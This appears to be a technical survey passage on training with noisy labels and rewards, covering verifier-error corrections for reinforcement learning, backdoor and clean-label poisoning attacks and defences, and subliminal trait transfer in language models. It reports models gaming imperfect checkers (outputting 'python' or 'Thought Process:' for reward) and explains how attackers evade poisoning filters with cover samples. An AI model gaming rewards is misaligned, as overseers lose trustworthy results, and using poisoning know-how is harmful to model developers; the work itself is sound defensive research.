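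Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the reward in the same way as the loss. If the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ<sub>0</sub> and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ<sub>1</sub>, the corrected reward is

(reward − ρ<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − ρ<sub>0</sub> − ρ<sub>1</sub>).

If wrong answers are accepted at a rate of 0.1 and correct ones are rejected at a rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 for a wrong one.

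This correction has no effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the checker accepts one answer in four, that answer gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the rewards were the original 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected rewards directly.

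They also propose a forward version that needs only ρ<sub>1</sub>. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ<sub>1</sub> and rejected ones a weight of ρ<sub>1</sub> − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones. They estimate ρ<sub>1</sub> by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

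With a real rule-based checker, this raised the average score on six sets of math problems from 31.6% to 33.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 41.1% to 43.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may come from dropping GRPO's normalization, which would change training even with perfect rewards.

In theory, random checker errors may need little correction. They shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by the factor 1 − ρ<sub>0</sub> − ρ<sub>1</sub>, but do not reverse it unless the two error rates add up to more than 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that a model still learns, but more slowly, when this factor is positive, makes no progress when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that results from experiments on code broadly match this, although accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting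 correct ones when the factor was the same.

### How much wrong rewards matter

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) appears to contradict *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Both papers came out that spring.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short programming problems and reversed some of the test results at random. With 20% noise, the model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct results, although given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly 3 points. At 30% the score was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it fell sharply.

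In these runs, the researchers reversed the results for a whole group of answers at once. When they instead reversed results separately for each answer or each test, 10% noise lowered the best score by about 4 points, though they did only two runs of each kind. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its effect on the model, so correct groups can cancel it out. Separate reversals change which answers look unusual within a group, and the normalization can magnify this change.

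Zhu and Kang changed the reference answers instead. Earlier researchers had used a set of mathematics problems to show that a model could learn from entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9 points lower on a standard test than it did after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When 10% of the answers were wrong, it scored about 1.5 points lower than with correct answers.

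The two kinds of noise differ in whether the same errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so at 20% noise a problem that came up ten times had correct results about eight times. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers also came from the model they were training, which already tended to produce them. Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not reliably help with these wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates, because it assumes that the checker's mistakes do not depend on the question.

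In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used lasting errors, replacing reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did clearly worse on the same subjects when 50% or more were replaced, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since some Qwen models had seen a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text.

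Improving after training on wrong answers is weaker evidence of tolerance than matching a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang's format result shows that a Qwen model can improve at mathematics from rewards unrelated to correctness, so some apparent tolerance may be skill the model already had. Some of the substituted answers may also have been right, as in the dataset Zhu and Kang cleaned.

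The best evidence on real mistakes comes from a study of database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from a widely used set and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. Checking and correcting 600 examples by hand is feasible, and here it raised scores far more than any change to the objective did.

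### Errors in one direction

The unbiased losses and corrected rewards all assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate. They can still work when all the errors go in one direction, as the example of missing tags shows, but they fail when the errors depend on something the model can learn.

Suppose an annotator always chooses the longer answer, which is the worse one in 20% of pairs. The developer measures an error rate of 20% and uses robust DPO with ε = 0.2. But the error rate is zero when the longer answer is better and 100% when it is worse. If the longer answer is worse and the model still gives the shorter one a probability of 0.74, ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the longer answer with a weight of 0.74. Robust DPO does so with a weight of 1.07, so the correction strengthens the annotator's bias. A separate error rate for each example would avoid this, and *Resurfacing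 the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) offers ways to estimate such rates for two-class problems. However, the developer cannot detect a bias this consistent from the labels alone.

A model trained with an automatic checker can find and exploit the checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the word was easier to produce than a correct answer. In another case, a language model judged the answers, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A checker's error rate measured before training is a poor estimate of its error rate during training, because the errors become more frequent as the model learns to cause them.

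An attacker's errors can be too rare to noticeably affect the measured error rate. If 100 of 10,000 preference pairs contain a trigger and a reversed choice, the error rate is 1% overall but 100% among pairs with the trigger. At the overall rate, robust DPO adds only 0.01 to each pair's weight. Raising ε would not help, because it adds the same amount to every pair's weight, including the planted ones.

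A bounded loss partly protects a classifier at first, because the planted label starts with a low probability and therefore a low weight. But the planted examples all share the same pattern, so learning from one raises the probability of the planted label on the rest. With *q* = 0.7, the weight of each planted example grows from 0.04 to 0.31 as that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so the classifier learns the pattern slowly at first and then faster.

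## Backdoor examples that are learned first

Planted examples in a backdoor attack can be the easiest in the dataset to learn. Pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so a network needs many features to recognise them. If an attacker puts the same yellow square on 500 pictures and labels them all "aeroplane", the network can predict all 500 labels from a single feature. Every planted picture also changes the network's weights in much the same direction, so the changes add up.

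Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, showed how simple the pattern is. They gave an image classifier a two-layer side branch from the input to the final classifier, and averaged its predictions with the main network's. Early in training, under five different attacks, the side branch was worse than the main network on clean pictures but sent more of the triggered pictures to the attacker's class. Their defence trains both branches while making their predictions differ, so that the side branch learns the backdoor, and then deletes the side branch.

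Small-loss selection doesn't remove examples like these. Suppose 1% of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and a developer drops the 10% with the highest loss. If the poisoned pictures all have a low loss, all 500 stay in the training set, and their share rises slightly, from 1% to 1.11%. Tracking each picture's loss during training doesn't help either, because a picture that the network learns in the first epoch and never forgets looks like an easy, correctly labelled one.

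### Two opposite findings

The evidence that networks learn backdoor examples first is mixed. Shen and Sanghavi added a small X or L to 250 CIFAR-10 pictures and gave them a false label. In the early epochs, their network was more accurate on the clean pictures than on the marked ones. Trimmed loss, which repeatedly retrains on the examples with the lowest loss, therefore worked as a defence. It discarded 2% of the data, about four times the number of poisoned pictures. In four tests, the attack's success rate fell from between 96% and 98% to between 0.1% and 1.3%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean pictures. The defence worked poorly unless the first rounds were stopped early.

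In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

Li and colleagues explained the earlier result by saying that it covered only simple attacks like BadNets. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was one of their own nine attacks, and the planted pictures were learned first there too. A more likely reason is the number of planted pictures, which was 5,000 in their study and 250 in the earlier one. A batch of 128 would contain, on average, about 13 pictures that teach the same shortcut in their study, and fewer than one in the earlier study. Li and colleagues also report that the loss on planted pictures falls faster when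 there are more of them. The two studies also used different triggers and networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of planted pictures.

### Isolating the easiest examples and unlearning them

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the examples with the lowest loss, which the network learns first, is not enough to prevent a backdoor. First, some planted pictures still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 pictures, so a filter that caught 98% of 5,000 planted pictures would leave enough for a working backdoor. Second, if the developer waits too long before filtering, many clean pictures also have a low loss.

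Anti-Backdoor Learning, their method, therefore uses the pictures it finds to remove the backdoor:

1. During the early epochs, train as usual on every example whose loss is above 0.5. If an example's loss is below 0.5, reverse the update so that its loss rises again.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the rest of training, minimise the average loss on the remaining 99% minus the average loss on the 1%.

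A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label. Step 1 is meant to keep the loss of clean examples near 0.5, while the loss of planted examples, which drops much faster, falls below it. A higher threshold would interfere with learning the clean examples, and a lower one would separate the two groups less well.

With 5,000 planted pictures among 50,000, step 2 can catch at most 500 of them, and the other 4,500 stay in the main set. Those 500 can be enough because the formula in step 3 gives the average over each set the same weight, and planted pictures make up all of the small set but only 9% of the large one. The push away from the attacker's label is about 11 times as strong as the push towards it. All the planted pictures share a trigger and a target class, so unlearning the link between the two on some pictures weakens it on the rest. Li and colleagues report that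 isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

Clean pictures that end up in the small set lower the network's accuracy, since step 3 trains it to get them wrong. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested the method against six attacks, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, average clean accuracy was about 88.5%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Attack success was below 7% for five attacks but 56% for WaNet, which warps the picture slightly instead of adding a visible mark. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method lost about 10 points of accuracy and failed completely against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Zhao and Wressnegger tried several loss thresholds for each attack and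 reported the best, which a developer who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

### What decides which examples come first

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested how the learning order depends on the strength of the backdoor. Large triggers and a high poisoned share make a backdoor strong, so the network fits the planted examples early. Small triggers and a low poisoned share weaken the backdoor, so the network fits the planted examples later. Cover samples, which carry the trigger but have the correct label, have the same weakening effect.

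Cover samples work by contradicting the planted ones. If a dataset has equal numbers of both, a network that looks only at the trigger can do no better than assign the attacker's class a probability of 0.5 on those pictures. The planted pictures then have a loss of at least 0.69 until the network learns to tell them apart from the cover samples, which takes longer.

Guo and colleagues compared Anti-Backdoor Learning with two checks of their own, each using ten verified clean pictures per class. The label check compares each picture's internal representation with the average for each class, and rejects the picture if the nearest class doesn't match its label. The distance check gives a negative weight to pictures whose representations are far from the clean ones, so the network unlearns them. The table shows the share of planted CIFAR-10 pictures that each method caught.

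| Attack and poisoned share | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Label check | Distance check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner, 5% | 95% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch in the corner, 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended pattern with cover samples, 5% | 0% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Blended pattern with cover samples, 0.3% | 0% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 93% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
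| Clean-label, 0.3% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 93% |

In this test, Anti-Backdoor Learning flagged the 5% of pictures with the lowest loss. With cover samples and 5% of the pictures poisoned, a random pick of the same size would have caught about 125 of the 2,500 planted pictures, but the method caught practically none. The network was therefore learning the planted pictures later than many of the clean ones, as Shen and Sanghavi had found with their 250.

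The patch at 0.3% is an intermediate case that both filters missed. Only 150 pictures carried it, but without a defence the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Anti-Backdoor Learning missed the planted pictures because the network learned many clean ones sooner, so those had an even lower loss. The label check missed them because by then the network had already learned to place them in the attacker's class.

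Cover samples make the attack less likely to succeed. The attack that used them succeeded 82% of the time at a 5% share and 51% at 0.3%, while the patch succeeded at least 99% of the time at both.

Adding clean examples without the trigger does not always dilute the poison, and can help a model learn the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a few poisoned examples may fail to teach a backdoor on their own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Suppose every poisoned example is a cooking question that contains a trigger word and has a bad answer. The bad answers could be due to the trigger word, the topic or the format. Adding ordinary cooking questions with good answers rules out the topic and the format, which leaves the trigger word. Clarke and colleagues conclude that judging examples one at a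 time can underestimate what a dataset will teach.

### Training a network to recognise the poison

Most successors to Anti-Backdoor Learning still begin by sorting the data. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes them as splitting it into a clean pool of trusted examples and a polluted pool that holds the poisoned examples and the remaining clean ones, then training differently on each. The methods differ in how they fill the pools.

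Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a network to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible, on the grounds that a backdoor is easier to learn than the real task:

1. Train normally for 20 epochs, and take the half of the data with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new network on that half, then raise its loss on the other half, so that it learns the backdoor and little else.
3. Use this network to divide the whole dataset into a suspicious part and a clean part. Take the half of the suspicious part with the lowest loss as the next training set, and repeat for 20 rounds.
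4. By now the network also has a low loss on clean pictures from the attacker's target class. Use the network from the first round, which is less specialised, to recover them.
5. Train the final model on everything that the method considers clean.

HARVEY sorts the pictures by a loss that is a multiple of the absolute error, 1 − *p*. Because this loss has an upper limit, the method can split the data at half that limit for any attack.

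Against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY removed 98.5% of the 5,000 planted pictures and about 2,400 clean ones. With the remaining 73 planted pictures, the attack had a success rate of 1.2%. Across all six attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed below 2%, and average accuracy with ResNet-18 was within half a point of that from ordinary training. The procedure took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

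Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to make the method fail by filling the dataset with copies of one clean picture, which are just as easy to learn as a trigger. Attack success stayed below 3%, although accuracy fell by up to about 5 points. They did not test the cover-sample attack that defeated Anti-Backdoor Learning. HARVEY's first step assumes that most of the poison is in the lower-loss half of the data. If most of it were in the other half, the new network would probably learn easy clean pictures and unlearn the backdoor, and the later sorting would be wrong.

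Guo and colleagues' combined method covers that case. In the main tests, every model it trained had an accuracy above 90% and an attack success rate below 2%, and training took about 15% longer. The method needs 100 pictures that someone has verified. With only ten, it wrongly flagged 7% of the clean pictures instead of 2%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 87%.

The research groups disagree about older defences, which is a reason not to rely on any one table of results. DBD, one of these defences, first trains without labels so that the network can't link the trigger to a class. Guo and colleagues found that it stopped the attacks that use false labels, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that two such attacks still succeeded almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Results can also change with the dataset. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ESTI, a recent method that also looks for low loss, caught all the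 planted pictures when 0.3% of CIFAR-10 carried the patch. It caught none in the same test on ImageNette, a small set of photographs.

### Clusters in the network's representations

When the loss doesn't distinguish planted pictures from clean ones, a developer can compare their representations, the lists of numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for them. The network recognises clean pictures of dogs by fur and ears but labels planted pictures "dog" because of the trigger, so their representations may differ even when their losses are identical.

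Detectors of this kind examine one label at a time, so poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data being examined. In CIFAR-10, 500 planted pictures are 1% of the dataset, but if all of them are labelled "dog", they are about 9% of the pictures with that label.

Activation clustering (2018) splits the representations for each label into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned, for instance because it is much smaller than the other. But it splits clean classes too, so a small group of images labelled "dog" might be poisoned or might just show dogs in snow.

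*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks (2018)* looks for a direction instead of a group:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the representations and subtract their average from each one.
3. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average along that direction.
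5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose ten pictures have the label "dog". Eight are clean, two at each of the four positions in the table, and the two planted pictures are both at (4, 3). The average of all ten is (0.8, 0.6), and in this example the direction of greatest variation is also (0.8, 0.6). A picture's projection onto this direction is 0.8 times its first centred number plus 0.6 times its second. The score is the square of this projection, because only the distance from the average matters, not the side.

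| Pictures | Representation | After centring | Projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Two clean | (−1, 0) | (−1.8, −0.6) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Two clean | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Two clean | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1.6) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Two planted | (4, 3) | (3.2, 2.4) | 4.0 | 16.00 |

Removing the pictures with the two highest scores removes both planted ones. According to the 2018 paper, for this to work there has to be a cut-off distance such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the planted ones lie within it, where ε is the poisoned share. Here ε is 0.2, and any cut-off between 1.8 and 4 meets this condition.

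The method can fail if the poison is rare or the clean pictures vary a lot for other reasons. A planted group adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance along its direction, where ε is the poisoned share and *d* is the group's distance from the clean average. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, compared with a variance of 0.5 among the clean pictures. With a poisoned share of 1%, the group would add only about 0.25. If the clean dogs also differed between indoor and outdoor photographs, and this difference produced a variance of 2 along another direction, the top direction would separate indoor from outdoor photographs and miss the poison.

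SPECTRE (2021) addresses this by first estimating how the clean data vary, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in every direction. The indoor–outdoor variance becomes 1 and the variance along the trigger's direction becomes about 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, so the poison again determines the direction of greatest variance.

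Researchers have since applied spectral signatures beyond image classifiers. *SCRUB-FL (2026)* uses them to flag examples that may be poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection (2025)* applies them to models that process computer code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

How well poisoned pictures separate from clean ones also depends on the network. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, pictures poisoned with BadNets formed a fairly isolated group in a network that had already trained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with the clean pictures in a network that started from random parameters.

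### Poison that does not separate

Qi and colleagues proposed cover samples in 2023 to defeat detectors of this kind. The effect of cover samples on the loss, which Guo and colleagues demonstrated later, was a side effect. If a network moved the representation of every picture with the trigger far towards "dog", it would misclassify the cover samples, so training favours a smaller shift. Suppose the planted pictures in the example move only to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 1 from the clean average instead of 5. Their score falls to 0.64, and the clean pictures at (−1, 0) now have the highest score, 1.0. A developer who removes the two highest-scoring pictures would delete clean pictures and keep the poison. The attacker can compensate for the smaller shift by using a different version of the trigger on the finished model.

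Guo and colleagues' distance check has the same weakness. With cover samples and a 0.3% poisoned share, it caught 7% of the planted pictures. Adding the label check raised this to 86%, which would still miss about 20 of 150 planted pictures, although attack success was below 2%. The label check works here because the network learns these pictures late. Hiding them among the clean representations weakens the shortcut that would otherwise make them easy to learn, so the defender can use late learning as a signal instead.

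A developer can also look for the backdoor without finding the planted examples. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, using the finished model and a small set of clean examples. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift that would move the representations of all the clean examples into that class. A backdoor brings the boundary of its target class closer to the other classes, so the shift for that class should be unusually small. If the shift were 3 for "dog" and between 8 and 11 for the other nine classes, "dog" would be the likely target. They then train the model further so that clean examples keep their correct class even after the shift.

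Iwahana and colleagues report low attack success and high accuracy on three image datasets. The calculation relies on the trigger affecting every picture similarly and on one class standing out from the rest. An attack with a different target for each kind of picture might meet neither condition.

### Images made too easy to learn

The same preference for easy patterns can ruin a model even when no one has planted a backdoor. Unlearnable examples, introduced in 2021, are pictures with small changes that make the training loss fall towards zero. People usually make these changes to protect photographs they publish, so that a model trained on them learns little of use. This is a form of clean-label poisoning because the labels are correct and the changes are hard to see.

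To make the changes, a program trains a network and adjusts the pictures at the same time, with both steps reducing the loss. This adds a faint pattern that predicts the label better than the picture's real content does. The pattern works like a trigger, except that every class has its own patterns and all the protected pictures carry them. A network trained on these pictures learns the patterns, and learning what a cat looks like would then barely reduce the loss further.

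Suppose all the training pictures in a ten-class set are altered in this way. The average training loss might fall to 0.05 within a few epochs, which looks excellent (it corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for the correct label). On ordinary pictures, which lack the patterns, the network might do little better than guess, with a loss of 2.3 or more. Held-out data reveal the problem only if they come from a different source. If the developer sets aside part of the same collection for testing, those pictures carry the patterns too, and test accuracy also looks excellent.

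When only some of the pictures are altered, the network can still learn from the others, so the damage may be little more than the loss of the altered ones. Small-loss selection would increase the damage. If 20% of the pictures are altered and a developer drops the 10% with the highest loss, the dropped pictures are likely to all be unaltered. The altered share then rises to 22%, and the network has fewer unaltered pictures, the only ones from which it could learn the classes.

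## Corrupted examples whose loss looks normal

Corrupted examples can have the same loss as clean ones even if nobody tried to hide them. This happens when annotators often make the same mistake on the same kind of picture.

Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs of dogs and wolves includes 300 huskies in snow, and annotators labelled 210 of these "wolf". Only 2.1% of all the labels are wrong, but 70% of the labels on huskies in snow are. A network that recognises huskies in snow as a group, but has not memorised individual pictures, will predict "wolf" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. In general, if a share *q* of a recognisable group has the same wrong label, the loss is −ln *q* on the wrong labels and −ln(1 − *q*) on the right ones.

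| Share with the wrong label (*q*) | Loss on wrong labels | Loss on right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Small-loss selection works when *q* is well below one half, but above one half it removes the correct labels. If the other photographs are easy, a developer who drops the 2.1% with the highest loss will remove all 90 correctly labelled huskies. Every remaining husky in snow is then labelled "wolf", and further training makes the network more confident in the mistake. Held-out pictures labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same error.

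Theoretical work often assumes that such noise is limited. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the error rates of the two classes to add up to less than 1 for every input. This keeps the label informative, but the most common label can still be wrong. Suppose that, among pictures that look alike, annotators label 70% of huskies "wolf" and 10% of wolves "dog". The rates add up to 0.8, so the condition holds, and a wolf is still more likely than a husky to be labelled "wolf" (90% against 70%). But most of the huskies are mislabelled, and the mislabelled huskies have a lower loss than the correctly labelled ones.

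### Results on instance-dependent noise

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven sets of medical images. For four of the sets, they produced instance-dependent noise with a network trained on correct labels. They drew each wrong label from the network's probabilities for the other classes, so a mislabelled image usually got the label of a class it resembled. But they chose which images to mislabel at random, so unclear images were no more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones. Real annotators' errors probably depend more on the image.

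The table gives accuracy averaged over the last five epochs. The tissue images have nine classes of similar size, while the skin lesions have seven classes of very different sizes.

| Images and share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, 20% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Tissue, 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| Tissue, 90% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
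| Skin lesions, 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| Skin lesions, 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% |

On the tissue images with 50% noise, most clean examples had a lower loss than the mislabelled ones, and Co-teaching kept nearly all the clean examples. The wrong labels were probably spread over several classes, so the correct label would still have been the most common for most kinds of tissue. At 90% noise, the correct label cannot be the most common if the errors favour one or two similar classes. At that noise level, the mislabelled examples also had small losses, and every method failed.

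On the skin lesions, selection did worse than ordinary training even when only 20% of the labels were wrong. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. For two of the smaller classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Their correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images. This is the danger to rare classes described earlier, and in medicine the rare class may matter most.

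The other three datasets contain errors from medical practice. In one, community health workers had graded photographs of the retina, and the researchers compared these grades with an expert consensus. The two methods that did best on average across these datasets keep every example and limit how closely the network can fit the labels. Methods that select examples had done best on the synthetic noise.

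Selecting examples by loss can also work less well later in training. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well a loss threshold separated clean from mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. The F1 score was 0.49 after 10 epochs and 0.29 after 60, because recall fell from 0.41 to 0.18. Even the earlier score is poor compared with how well loss can separate out random errors.

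Li and Zhu describe another recipe, which places the errors near the boundary between two classes. A network gives each class a probability of about 0.5 there, so the loss is about 0.69 whichever label the picture has. If people mostly mislabel pictures that are also hard for networks, the mislabelled pictures will have losses similar to those of some correctly labelled ones.

### A limit on every filter

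The more the scores of corrupted and clean examples overlap, the less well a filter can separate them, whether the score is the loss or any other measurement. The table below uses invented figures to show the share of corrupted examples and the share of clean examples in each range of loss.

| Loss | Corrupted | Clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
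| 1 to 2 | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Above 2 | 20% | 10% | +10 |

When a filter flags a row, it adds the row's corrupted share to the true-positive rate and its clean share to the false-positive rate, so the gap between the two rates changes by the number in the last column. The gap is largest when the filter flags every row where this number is positive. It then flags 50% of the corrupted examples and 30% of the clean ones, a gap of 20 points.

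This largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|,

where *P*(*s*) and *Q*(*s*) are the shares of corrupted and clean examples with score *s*. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Recalculating or rescaling the same score cannot increase it, although combining the score with new information can. A filter that catches 60% of the corrupted examples and flags 1% of the clean ones, for instance, needs a score with a distance of at least 0.59.

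Consistent errors can give wrong and right labels the same overall distribution of losses, even when the loss separates them within every group. Suppose one group of 100 pictures has 30 wrong labels and another has 70. Across both groups, 30 of the 100 wrong labels have a loss of 1.20 and 70 have a loss of 0.36. The 100 right labels have the same split, so a filter that uses only the loss can do no better than flagging pictures at random. Even a developer who knows each picture's group needs some trusted labels to tell which group has mostly wrong labels.

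Because of this limit, if a filter has a gap of 50 points, the distance must be at least 0.5. But a filter can fail even when the distributions are far apart, because it might have used a bad threshold or flagged examples at the wrong end of the scale.

### Clean-label poisoning

An attacker can make corrupted examples resemble clean ones. In a clean-label backdoor, a poisoned picture of a dog still has the label "dog", so its loss is low for the same reason as any other dog picture's. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary dog picture and 0.99 on a poisoned one after learning the trigger, the poisoned picture's loss is 0.01 instead of 0.05, but many easy clean pictures also have a loss that low.

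The correct label also makes the attack harder. The network can already predict "dog" from the animal, so learning the trigger reduces the loss only slightly. A trigger can still have an effect because it is the same in every poisoned picture. With many such pictures, the network may learn the trigger early enough for the defender to notice. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this happened when 5% of the data was poisoned, but not when 0.3% was.

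In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to only 20 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, all from the target class, and left the labels alone. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the same pattern on a network trained on clean data. Seven earlier clean-label attacks, limited to 20 pictures and equally faint changes, succeeded at most 10% of the time. With a single poisoned picture, the new attack still succeeded 74% of the time, so removing 19 of the 20 would not have stopped it.

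These figures are for small pictures and one type of network. Against two transformers trained from scratch with the same 20 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 36% and 50% of the time. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the attack needed 520 poisoned pictures, or 40% of the target class, to succeed 84% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then used existing defences to try to find the 20 pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning failed because the poisoned pictures had losses similar to or higher than those of clean pictures, so it discarded clean data instead. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.4%, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

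They also tested PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed for clean-label backdoors. It tracks how each training example changes the network's parameters and compares this with the effect of examples known to be clean. PoisonSpot flagged 73.8% of the clean pictures but only one of the 20 poisoned ones, because the clean pictures' scores varied so much.

This is worse than random flagging, which would have caught about 15. Reversing the filter's rule would have caught 19 of the 20 poisoned pictures and flagged 26% of the clean ones, so the scores seem to contain some information about the poison. But a defender who didn't know which pictures were poisoned would have no reason to reverse the rule, and 20 pictures from one attack are too few to justify reversing it in general.

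Defenders who know the pattern can blur the pictures to weaken the attack. Strong blurring reduced its success to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to about 10% to 13% on the larger photographs. However, a version adapted to blurring, with more poisoned pictures, succeeded more than half the time on both.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Clean-label backdoors add something to each poisoned example that a defender could see, at least in principle. With language models, an unwanted preference can spread through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. This is called subliminal learning, and researchers first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

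1. A researcher instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then asks it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than three-digit numbers and separators.
3. A second model, the student, is a copy of the same original model without the instruction. The researcher fine-tunes it on the lists.
4. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

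The instruction to love cats appears to slightly change which numbers the teacher generates. The student learns to imitate this output, and the easiest way to do this may be an internal change that also makes the student favour cats.

A filter that checks one list at a time can detect little. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of some number from 0.010 to 0.012. If a developer scores the lists with the original model, that number has a loss of 4.6 whichever teacher generated it. Only its frequency differs, by 0.2 percentage points, and the rest of the evidence has to come from small differences in other numbers. This is an inference from how the data is made, since nobody has reported the losses on such lists.

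A defender who has the teacher model can locate the signal. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that compared the teacher's predictions with the student's and found that the effect disappeared when training ignored the tokens on which the two disagreed. But a developer who buys data or collects it from the web usually does not have the model that generated it.

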